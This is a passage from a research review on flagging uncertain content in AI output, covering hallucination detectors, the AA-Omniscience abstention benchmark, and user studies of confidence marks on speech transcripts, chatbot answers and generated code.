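Semantic entropy was barely better than guessing, so many of the errors must have looked as certain as the correct answers. The best activation-based detector did somewhat better, but far worse than Obeso and colleagues' probes did on invented names and dates. One likely reason is that both options are real people, so each mistake is a relational error, which Obeso and colleagues list as a main limitation of their probes.

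The outside checker scored nearly perfectly because it had the evidence. The models also did better with the same evidence. When the prompt included both profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the error rate of the worst, DeepSeek V3.2 Chat, fell from 37.2% to 3.4%.

Neither study shows that probes can detect a falsehood that a model has learned as fact. Simhi and colleagues tested probes on facts the models had learned correctly. If a model has stored "Arctic fox" as Greenland's national animal, its activations may look much like those for any other learned fact, so a probe would have little to detect.

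### Declining to answer

A model can also deal with doubt by declining a question. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched with 6,000 questions in 42 topics, measures how often models do this when they cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

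The formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly has a rate of 100%. One that answers 40 correctly and 20 incorrectly and declines to answer 40 has a rate of 33%, although it makes twice as many errors.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Current leading models therefore differ widely in how readily they guess.

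The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Together with the rates, these scores imply that Claude answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Gemini answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Gemini avoided many errors by declining to answer, but it may also have declined some questions that it would have got right.

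Developers can change this behaviour quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher, at 59%, but in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions of the test are not directly comparable.

A high rate doesn't show that a model has high confidence in its wrong answers, because the benchmark ignores token probabilities and counts a low-confidence guess the same as a high-confidence error. A model may answer every question because its training rewarded guessing, while its internal signals still indicate which answers are doubtful. A flag based on those signals could catch many of the errors. Errors may be harder to flag in a model that often declines to answer, because they have already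 passed whatever test it uses to decide when to decline.

Declining to answer a question also differs from flagging a passage within an answer. A model can decline if a user asks only for someone's birthday. If the user asks for a biography, declining would also withhold the correct information the model could give, so it would need to omit the birthday or mark it as uncertain. AA-Omniscience uses short questions, so it doesn't test whether models can do either.

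## Experiments with people correcting marked transcripts

Marking doubtful words improves a corrected transcript only if people check those words more carefully without neglecting the others. Researchers have tested marked transcripts since at least 2001 and have found little or no overall gain in correction.

### Correcting Whisper's transcripts live

Kuhn and colleagues, who compared nine speech recognition engines, also tested whether confidence marks help people correct errors. They recruited 36 students and researchers, all native German speakers, to correct Whisper's transcripts of three German recordings. Each recording lasted three minutes, and the transcripts had word error rates between 5.5% and 6.3%. Participants edited while the recording played and could not replay any of it.

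Each person used three versions of the interface in varying order. One had no marks. Another put a wavy red line, like a spellchecker's, under words that scored below a threshold between 0.70 and 0.88, about 4% of all words. The third used a threshold of 0.99 and underlined 13% to 21% of words. The researchers told participants that a marked word could be right and an unmarked one wrong. Ratings in the table run from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

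| | No marks | Few marks | Many marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words underlined | 0% | about 4% | 13% to 21% |
| Reduction in word error rate | 47% | 48% | 45% |
| Odds of editing a marked error, relative to an unmarked one | – | 2.64 | 1.31 |
| Rated quality of the transcript | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Rated correctness of the marks | – | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Rated usefulness of the marks | – | 4.1 | 3.3 |

People removed about half of the errors in every condition, and the small differences between conditions could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.77). But the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The difference between no marks and few marks has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if the conditions are treated as independent. The true margin is probably somewhat narrower, because the same people worked in both conditions.

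The marks did affect which errors people edited. With few marks, the odds of editing an error were 2.64 times as high if it was underlined. For example, if people edited 40% of the unmarked errors, they would have edited about 64% of the marked ones. With many marks, the ratio fell to 1.31, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 2.03, so the data are compatible with both no link and a doubling of the odds.

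Heavy marking probably stopped drawing people's attention because so many of the marks were wrong. Recordings in this collection average 466 words, so the third interface would have shown a new mark every two or three seconds, compared with about every ten seconds for the second interface. A transcript of that length would contain fewer than 30 errors but at least 60 marks, so more than half the marks would be false alarms even if they covered every error.

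Sixteen participants commented on the marks. Ten found them irritating, seven said they had begun to ignore them after a while, and three had been optimistic before trying them. Most participants preferred few or no marks, although the published preference counts add up to 40 for 36 people, so at least one count is wrong.

Bondarenko and colleagues hope to save time by letting correctors skip the unmarked text. Kuhn and colleagues' experiment could not measure this saving because participants had to follow the recording from start to finish. Kuhn and colleagues expect marks to be ineffective for unhurried correction too, but they infer this from the confidence scores and did not test it.

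Live correction is still a realistic task. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), 75 people corrected captions as they appeared, a cheaper alternative to trained captioners for deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

### What happens to unmarked errors

To learn whether marks make people overlook other errors, researchers need to know how often people find the same kinds of errors in unmarked transcripts. *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) reports this comparison with 16 volunteers at the University of Cambridge.

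Participants read a paragraph of about 20 words and dictated it to a recogniser. The original text then disappeared, and participants clicked on every error they could find in the transcript. The software had the correct text and fixed each error as soon as it was clicked, so the experiment measured error detection without typing time. Each person checked 20 paragraphs with marks and 20 without. The word error rate was 8.5%.

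The marks were red underlines that grew more intense as confidence fell. Unlike the marks in the German experiment, they also showed likely omissions, which appeared as underlined gaps. This was possible because the experiment used an older type of recogniser that could estimate the probability that it had dropped a word.

People found 84% of the errors with marks and 81% without. They took 9.7 seconds to check a paragraph with marks and 9.0 seconds without. Neither difference was significant. Vertanen and Kristensson then separated the errors by confidence. They counted errors with confidence above 0.9 as unmarked because the underline was too pale to see.

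| Errors found | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.9 or below (visibly underlined) | 81% | 92% |
| Confidence above 0.9 (no visible underline) | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

With marks, people found 11 percentage points more of the marked errors and 11 points fewer of the unmarked ones. The gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.001), but the loss was not (*p* = 0.085). Each person saw only about 13 unmarked errors per condition, so the estimate of the loss is imprecise.

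If both effects are real, they set a minimum quality for useful marks. Let *r* be the recall, the share of errors that the marks cover. The change in the share of errors people find is then

$$\Delta = 0.11\,r - 0.11\,(1 - r)$$

Marks help when they cover more than half of the errors and otherwise do harm. The overall figures in the table imply that the marks covered roughly 60%, which gives a gain of 2 to 3 points. The nine engines that Kuhn and colleagues compared had an average recall of about 52%, which gives a gain of less than half a point. Counting missing words lowers their recall to about 43% and turns the gain into a loss of 1.5 points.

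The same formula gives a worse result for fabrications written with high confidence. If marks covered only a fifth of them, people would find about 7 points fewer than in plain text. This assumes that people treat invented passages like misrecognised words, which the experiment did not test.

The participants had also read and spoken the text moments earlier, so they could compare the transcript with memory. Most correctors lack this advantage, and someone correcting a stranger's interview might depend more on the marks.

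### Other early experiments

In 2001, Suhm and colleagues tested marks on dictated text in which the recogniser got about a quarter of the words wrong. People corrected the text no faster with marks. Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that marks become useless at such error rates, because so much of the text is marked that people check all of it anyway. They used a much more accurate recogniser in their own experiment, because they wanted an error rate like what novices would get from commercial software of the time.

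The evidence on voicemail is harder to interpret. In 2006, Burke and colleagues shaded the words of voicemail transcripts according to confidence. Kuhn and colleagues cite this work as showing that marking doubtful words made corrections slightly more accurate but did not change editing speed. Vertanen and Kristensson point out that the shading was meant to help people skim a message and skip the unreliable words rather than correct it, and that Burke and colleagues never compared shaded with unshaded transcripts. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether the shading caused any improvement.

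In 2004, Vemuri and colleagues compared marked and unmarked text in a program that shows transcripts alongside recordings as people listen. The marks did not change how well people understood the recordings.

### Warnings in sound

People using a smart speaker can't see a transcript, so warnings about possible errors have to be audible. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025) tested such warnings with 48 people recruited online. Participants each recorded 40 short phrases, which Google's recogniser transcribed with a word error rate of 15%. A synthetic voice then read out each result once, and participants judged whether it matched the phrase they had been given.

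The researchers compared four ways of playing the result. In two of them, the playback changed if the recogniser's confidence in the whole phrase was below 0.93. This warned listeners that the phrase might contain an error but did not show which word was doubtful.

| Playback | Phrases judged correctly | Time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at normal speed | 80% | 4.5 s |
| Everything slowed by 30% | 76% | 5.4 s |
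| Only low-confidence phrases slowed | 85% | 4.9 s |
| Beep before low-confidence phrases | 79% | 5.4 s |

Selective slowing had the best result, but only its advantage over slowing everything was statistically significant. Its lead over normal playback, the comparison that matters most, could be chance (*p* = 0.1). The lead also has no obvious explanation, because the beep gave listeners the same warning and did not help, and neither did slower speech on its own.

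The beep probably didn't fail because of a poor detector. In a pilot with 12 people, the detector caught 85% of the phrases with errors and wrongly flagged 25% of those without at the 0.93 threshold. That recall is much higher than the engines' recall for single words, partly because it is easier to detect that a phrase contains an error than to locate the error. Nowrin and Vertanen do not report whether listeners missed more errors in phrases without a warning, so the study doesn't show whether the absence of a beep falsely reassured them.

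When participants thought a phrase contained an error, they had to locate it. Across all four conditions, they located 62% of the missing words and 49% of the wrong words, but only 2% of the added words. In one example from the study, a speaker says "I do recommend your book" and the recogniser adds "really" and "group". The low figure may partly reflect the interface, since participants had to report an added word by pressing a button between two words of the original phrase. It still suggests that people would struggle to detect fabrications by ear, because these usually consist of added words.

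### Captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers

Deaf readers often cannot check a doubtful word against the recording, as hearing correctors can. They can see from a mark that a caption may be wrong, but the mark does not help them find out what the speaker said.

In a pilot study, Larwan Berke and colleagues showed 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing students and 11 hearing students 12 styles of caption on videos of simulated business meetings (Berke, Kafle et al., 2017, *Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for Captioning One-on-One Meetings*). The pilot produced no significant results but guided the design of a larger study.

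The larger study, *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth, 2017), had 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. It compared plain captions with three versions that put the uncertain words in italics, underlined them or printed them in bold yellow. Participants liked the idea of marks, but after trying them 86.4% ranked the plain captions first. Their most common complaint was distraction, because they were already dividing their attention between the captions and the speaker. They also thought the marked captions were less accurate, although all versions had the same word error rate of 23.2%.

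*Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) reports another study in which readers preferred marks. In it, 24 pupils aged 13 to 19 at a school for the deaf read Sinhala captions through augmented-reality glasses during lessons. They ranked red wavy underlines first and small emoticons second, both well ahead of no marks, but found plain captions the least distracting.

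The pupils may have valued the marks because they had another way to follow the teacher. In interviews before the study, one student said that knowing which words were wrong would make it possible to ignore them and concentrate on lip-reading. Students had also helped to design the marks, including the emoticons. Neither study measured whether the marks helped readers notice more errors or led them to miss more of the unmarked ones, so the results concern preference and comfort.

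### False alarms and false reassurance

Marks can fail because people learn from false alarms to ignore them, or because people assume unmarked text is right. The evidence for the first problem is fairly direct. Seven of Kuhn and colleagues' participants said they had stopped paying attention to the marks, and when there were many marks, marking an error was no longer clearly linked to whether people edited it. People who ignored the marks corrected about as well as they would have without any, so the marks irritated them and went unused but did no other harm.

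False reassurance could do more harm, but the evidence for it is weaker. It rests mainly on the drop from 82% to 71% in the Cambridge experiment, which is just short of statistical significance. Vertanen and Kristensson call it "plausible" that participants trusted the marks and stopped checking the other words.

The same effect may have occurred in the German experiment. If half of the underlined words in the version with few marks were real errors, as in Whisper's English transcripts, the marks would have covered about a third of all errors. People would then have had to fix about 64% of the marked errors and 40% of the unmarked ones to match the overall reduction of 48% and the odds ratio of 2.64. Without marks, they fixed about 47% of all errors, so the marks could have lowered the share of unmarked errors they fixed by 7 percentage points and raised the share of marked errors they fixed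 by 17.

The calculation assumes that low-confidence errors are no easier to spot than high-confidence ones when nothing is marked. That was true in the Cambridge experiment, where people working without marks found 81% of the low-confidence errors and 82% of the high-confidence ones. It might not be true of Whisper, whose low-confidence errors could include more obvious nonsense. Kuhn and colleagues could check this by splitting the errors in their unmarked condition by confidence, but they did not publish that split.

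Berke and colleagues found that marks can also make readers trust the whole text less. In the German experiment, transcript ratings fell from 5.9 without marks to 5.4 with many, but the difference was not significant. Lower trust might protect readers from unmarked fabrications, or it might only make them give up on an adequate transcript.

One way to limit false alarms is to give each interruption a price. Parashar and colleagues, whose system asks speakers to repeat doubtful passages, charge a cost *c*<sub>*I*</sub> for each interruption and *c*<sub>*R*</sub> for each repeated word. For a single stretch of *n* words, a request is worthwhile if

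$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bar{m}_k > c_I + n\,c_R$$

where $\bar{m}_k$ is the number of errors that repetition should correct at word *k* and in the gap before it. If an interruption costs as much as one error and each repeated word a tenth of that, the system should ask about a four-word stretch only if it expects to correct more than 1.4 errors there. An editor could use the same rule to decide which passages to mark, with the corrector's attention as the cost. It would show one mark for a damaged passage in place of several scattered ones. Parashar and colleagues leave the design of user interfaces to future work.

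### Invented passages remain untested

None of these experiments tested whether marks helped people find an invented sentence planted in a transcript. The errors were ordinary and mostly affected a word or two, and the older recognisers were less prone than Whisper to write fluent passages that nobody spoke.

Marking single words may work poorly for invented passages. If only the first word of an invented sentence has a low probability, the interface will underline just that word. A corrector who listens closely to the recording would probably notice that nobody said the sentence, but one who only reads the transcript might replace the underlined word and keep the rest.

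*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) has already used planted errors to test automatic checkers. It asked language models to score two versions of the same clinical note, one sound and one with a planted omission, addition or alteration. One standard method gave the faulty note the worse score in 89% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 57% of pairs with an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

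A similar design would work for people correcting marked transcripts. Researchers could insert invented sentences into real transcripts, mark only some of them for one group, and give a second group the same transcripts without any marks. The difference in how many of the sentences unmarked for both groups each group caught would measure false reassurance. Running the experiment with and without the recording would also show whether marks can replace listening, as correctors who skip unmarked text assume.

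## Experiments with people using marked AI answers and code

Unlike someone correcting a transcript, who can check it against the recording, a person reading a chatbot's answer usually has nothing to compare it with and must either accept it or look for evidence elsewhere. Experiments on marked AI answers therefore mostly measure reliance, meaning how much people base their decisions on the system's output.

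### How researchers measure reliance

Many of these experiments use yes-or-no questions and an AI system that gets half of them wrong. Agreement is the share of questions on which a person's final answer matches the system's. On its own it can't show whether marks help, because following a right answer is sensible and following a wrong one is overreliance. Researchers therefore also measure agreement with right answers (*A*<sub>R</sub>) and with wrong answers (*A*<sub>W</sub>) separately. When there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. If π is the share of the system's answers that are right, the person's final accuracy is

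$$\text{accuracy} = \pi A_R + (1 - \pi)(1 - A_W)$$

When the system is right half the time, accuracy is ½ + (*A*<sub>R</sub> − *A*<sub>W</sub>)/2, so it improves only if the gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones widens. A good mark lowers agreement with wrong answers without changing agreement with right ones.

Testing people on so many wrong answers can make marks look more helpful than they would be in practice. Suppose marks lower agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and with right answers by 5. If half the answers are wrong, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If only a tenth are wrong, accuracy falls by 3.5 points, because for every 100 answers the marks lead people to reject 4.5 more right answers and only 1 more wrong one.

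Researchers measure checking behaviour as a separate outcome, by logging clicks on links, web searches and time spent, and by asking people what they based their answers on. In one experiment with a search chatbot, people said they had used the linked sources for about two thirds of the questions, but the logs recorded a click for only about a third.

### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

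*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty. In the study, 192 people in the United States answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Nearly all had a university degree, and none had a medical job. Everyone saw the same answers from the language model GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong, and could open the links in an answer or search Google in a side panel.

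A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw words shaded red, with darker shading for lower token probability, and could set a threshold to hide the fainter marks. The third group saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty percentage. The fourth group saw one percentage for the whole answer. The model generated the percentages in the last two displays when prompted to rate its uncertainty.

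The table gives estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and questions, and these differ from the raw percentages by a few points. For example, people who saw answers without marks agreed with 47% of the wrong ones, while the model's estimate is 52%.

| | No marks | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all answers | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
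| Agreement when the AI was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Final accuracy | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

Marking words increased agreement with the AI about equally for right and wrong answers. The gap in agreement between right and wrong answers went from 31.0 to 31.3 points, so accuracy could not improve. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The rise in agreement only just reached significance, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so this result needs replication.

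The diagram of reasoning steps left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. The estimated chance that a participant clicked a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the chance of a web search fell from 34% to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. Checking less seems to have done them little harm, perhaps because checking rarely settled these questions. One participant reported verifying carefully and being very confident, but got only half the answers right.

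Opinions of the shaded words were divided. Some participants used them to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

These results depend on the uncertainty scores behind the displays. GPT-4o mini is an old model by late 2026, and the researchers chose not to select answers with good uncertainty scores, because they wanted to reproduce what current systems would show. They also balanced the eight questions by amount of uncertainty. If they did this separately for the right and wrong answers, no display of the scores could have helped people tell them apart. The three displays also differed in how they looked and where their scores came from, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of marking smaller or larger units.

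### Doubt expressed in words

Villavicencio and colleagues adapted their questions and measures from a 2024 experiment on verbal hedges, which had a more encouraging result. Its 404 participants answered eight medical questions, most of them with help from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, whose answers were again half wrong. For some participants, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" of certain answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". Others saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Participants without the AI system searched for answers themselves.

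| | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, and both changes were significant. When half the answers are wrong, accuracy can rise while agreement falls only if people mainly reject the wrong ones, which is the purpose of a good mark. The hedges therefore undid most of the harm from an unreliable assistant, but people with no AI still did at least as well.

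The impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of hedge was not significant either, so the experiment is only weak evidence that first-person hedges work better. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid them.

Small changes in an answer's wording can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is uncertain. The overall range is still too wide to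 be chance. A language model's hedges effectively set how much readers rely on its answers, whether or not the hedges match its chance of being right.

### Marks in computer code

Programmers can test a doubtful passage by running it, so code should be a favourable setting for marks. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks. Each task came with a faulty solution written in June 2022 by OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. The programmers had ten minutes per task to repair the code and could run a set of tests at any time.

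Each person did one task without marks, one with marks based on token probability, and one with marks based on which tokens people were likely to edit. The researchers adjusted the thresholds so that both methods marked almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters across the three tasks. The methods therefore differed mainly in where they put the marks.

| | No marks | Low token probability | Likely to need editing |
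|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Marked tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed when unmarked | – | 23% | 47% |
| Usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Marks based on token probability had no measurable benefit. People changed the marked tokens about as often as the same tokens without marks. One participant described the marks as noise and ignored them.

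People changed 65% of the tokens likely to be edited when those tokens were marked, up from 47%. With these edit marks, they also finished about 10% faster than with the probability marks. The advantage over no marks was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The ten-minute limit probably hid part of the effect on speed, because it cut off 70% of attempts without marks or with probability marks, compared with 44% of attempts with edit marks.

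The two methods differ because a programmer wants to know what is wrong, while token probability measures how many other ways the code could have continued. A new variable can have almost any name, so each name gets a low probability even though any of them would work. In a task to convert numbers to base 7, the probability marks fell on correct keywords such as "class", "if" and "return". Only the edit marks highlighted the real fault, an extra "0" at the end of every result.

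Another solution used "end" as a keyword, but Python has no such keyword. The probability marks missed this error because the code before it also broke Python's rules and made "end" a likely continuation. Similarly, speech recognisers complete invented sentences with high confidence because the earlier invented words make the next ones likely.

The edit marks, however, were close to an answer key. Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine other programmers correct the same three solutions, six per task, and marked the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. No system could do this for new code. The researchers suggest training a general model on records of how programmers edit suggestions, but they did not build one. Their experiment is best read as an estimate of how much very accurate marks could help.

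Participants rated even these marks only neutral for usefulness. They complained that a mark showed where a problem was, but not what it was or whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line.

### Confidence labels and an audience of 5,151

In the largest experiment of this kind, and one of the most recent, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed a single screenshot of a chatbot conversation to each of 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly (*When Should I Trust This?*, October 2026). The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. Half the versions contained a wrong answer, such as a recommendation to water the snake plant every day.

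Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw one of five indicators: a small label reading high or low confidence, the same information in a more prominent speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

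The table shows each factor's partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that it explained after setting aside the variation explained by the other factors.

| | Perceived accuracy | Trust before the reveal | Trust after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of indicator | 0.2% | 0.3% | No significant effect |
| Topic | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Whether the answer was right | 0.7% | 0.2% | 48.5% |

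The indicators had tiny effects even before the reveal. Participants trusted answers with confidence labels or source icons slightly more than answers with percentages, but no indicator changed trust significantly compared with a plain answer. Topic mattered more, and participants trusted medical answers least regardless of the indicator.

Participants also had great difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, giving them average accuracy ratings of 3.78 and 3.63, respectively. A good indicator could therefore have helped a lot, but the experiment could not test one because it paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike. It instead measured whether people respond to an indicator, although an ideal reader would have ignored the ones shown.

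Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. Indicators could still be useful, since people need a hint about correctness only before they learn the truth. Outside an experiment, most readers are never told whether an answer is right, so they may act on their first impression.

Warren and colleagues also acknowledge that people judged one static screenshot, made no decision based on it and could not click on anything. These limits may partly explain why the effects were smaller than those of verbal hedges on actual answers.

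The team's interviews with eight users before the experiment suggest another reason for the weak response. Some understood "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so the user wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage would mislead a reader who takes it to mean something other than the chance that the answer is right.

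### Sources, contradictions and counterarguments

Besides marking possible errors, a system can give sources so that people can check its answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The table shows how often people agreed with the answers. The last row is the average of the published accuracy for right and wrong answers.

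| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the AI was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Final accuracy | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |

When people saw only the answer, the wrong answers were more persuasive than the right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer, while sources increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.

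Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, so most got little direct benefit from the links. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they had links but opened none and 20% when there were no links. People who click may be more careful, so reading the sources may not explain all of this difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which can't be assumed with a system that invents references.

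Some explanations contradicted themselves. The wrong answer about Brazil put its population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, readers can verify a contradiction on the spot, unlike a low token probability. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for readers.

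A system can also state the case against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems, so they had to rely on what they saw. The researchers measured false trust, the share of answers a person accepts that are actually wrong:

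$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{accepted and wrong}}{\text{accepted}}$$

False trust was 47% when people saw only the answer, 44% with an explanation in its favour and 41% with arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. People judged 53.8% of the answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, and 60.4% when they saw either the model's full reasoning or the two-sided arguments. The reasoning helped people accept right answers, while the two-sided arguments also helped them reject wrong ones. With 25 people per group, the 6.6-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

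### Colour-coding and trust

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) compared designs for showing factuality scores in two experiments with 208 people. Participants preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase according to its score. Do and colleagues also report that participants found it easier to check the accuracy of this coloured text than of plain text.

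The preference contrasts with the complaints about visual noise from people who saw shaded words. A phrase is easier to interpret than a single word, and a factuality score is closer to what readers want to know than a token probability. In an earlier experiment with similar designs, reported in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), the researchers wrote the answer and assigned the scores by hand, so the scores were better than those of any real detector. People in that experiment who had at first thought the answer accurate lost trust when the scores exposed its errors.

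Colouring can raise trust in one experiment and lower it in another, and both results can be desirable, because trust should fall when an answer contains errors and rise when it doesn't. A change in average trust is therefore weak evidence of whether a display works.

Systems can also hide doubtful text. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested several strategies on 148 people and found that leaving out or blurring the less factual content earned more trust than the other strategies, without making the answers seem worse. That added trust would be justified provided the detector had removed the errors. If it missed a confident fabrication, the reader would see a cleaner answer that still contained it, with no sign that the system had removed anything.

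Highlighting can also make people too suspicious. In 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson compared ways of reducing overreliance on AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment of this kind that used highlighting on numerical estimates and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Warren and colleagues report that highlighting in Bo, Wan and Anderson's study led people to follow fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. If the system is usually right, this could easily make people's decisions worse.

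### Why the results differ

The quality of the signal explains much of the disagreement. Marks on individual words or tokens helped most clearly in the programming experiment, when they recorded corrections that other people had made. Marks based on token probabilities did not help in that experiment or improve accuracy on medical questions. These results fit the offline tests, in which token probabilities caught only a minority of fabricated names and dates in long answers. Nobody has yet shown readers the output of the best probes and measured whether the readers catch more errors, so the benefit of a realistic detector that is better than token probabilities is unknown.

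The task determines what a person can do with a warning. A false alarm does little harm if the reader can quickly confirm that the passage is right. Programmers could run their code, and people with good sources could look up a population figure. The medical questions were hard enough that even a determined search often failed, leaving the reader to guess.

Readers of long answers must also choose what to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, watched 12 people read biographies and explanations written by a language model. The readers doubted single dates, whole paragraphs and relationships, such as whether a person of Italian ancestry had grown up in San Francisco. Marks on separate words can't show this last kind of doubt.

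Mei and colleagues then built an interface that groups doubtful content into a ranked list of items to check, with a reason for each doubt and suggested actions. Eighteen people used both this list and ordinary confidence cues in a task that limited how much they could check. With the list, they checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and reported a lower workload. The list addresses the programmers' complaint that marks gave no reason, but the study had no condition without cues, so it can't show how either display compares with unmarked text.

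Marks can also reduce overreliance less when readers are already sceptical. The AI was right half the time in both the 2024 hedging experiment and a similar one by Villavicencio and colleagues, but people agreed with 81% of the unhedged answers in the first and 67% of the unmarked answers in the second. The answers and participants differed, but the researchers also found that many people already expected AI systems to make mistakes.

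### Wrong answers that carry no warning

For confident fabrications, the main question is how people treat unmarked text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a detector of uncertain passages, warns that readers of a partly highlighted answer may assume the rest has been checked. The danger is greatest for false claims that a model repeats in every sample, since these stay unmarked. *SpanUQ* recommends telling users that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness.

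When Warren and colleagues attached a high-confidence indicator to an answer, people rated its accuracy at 3.77, compared with 3.62 when the indicator showed low confidence. The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a confident label made false answers slightly more believable. The effect was small, but as large as that of the answer actually being correct.

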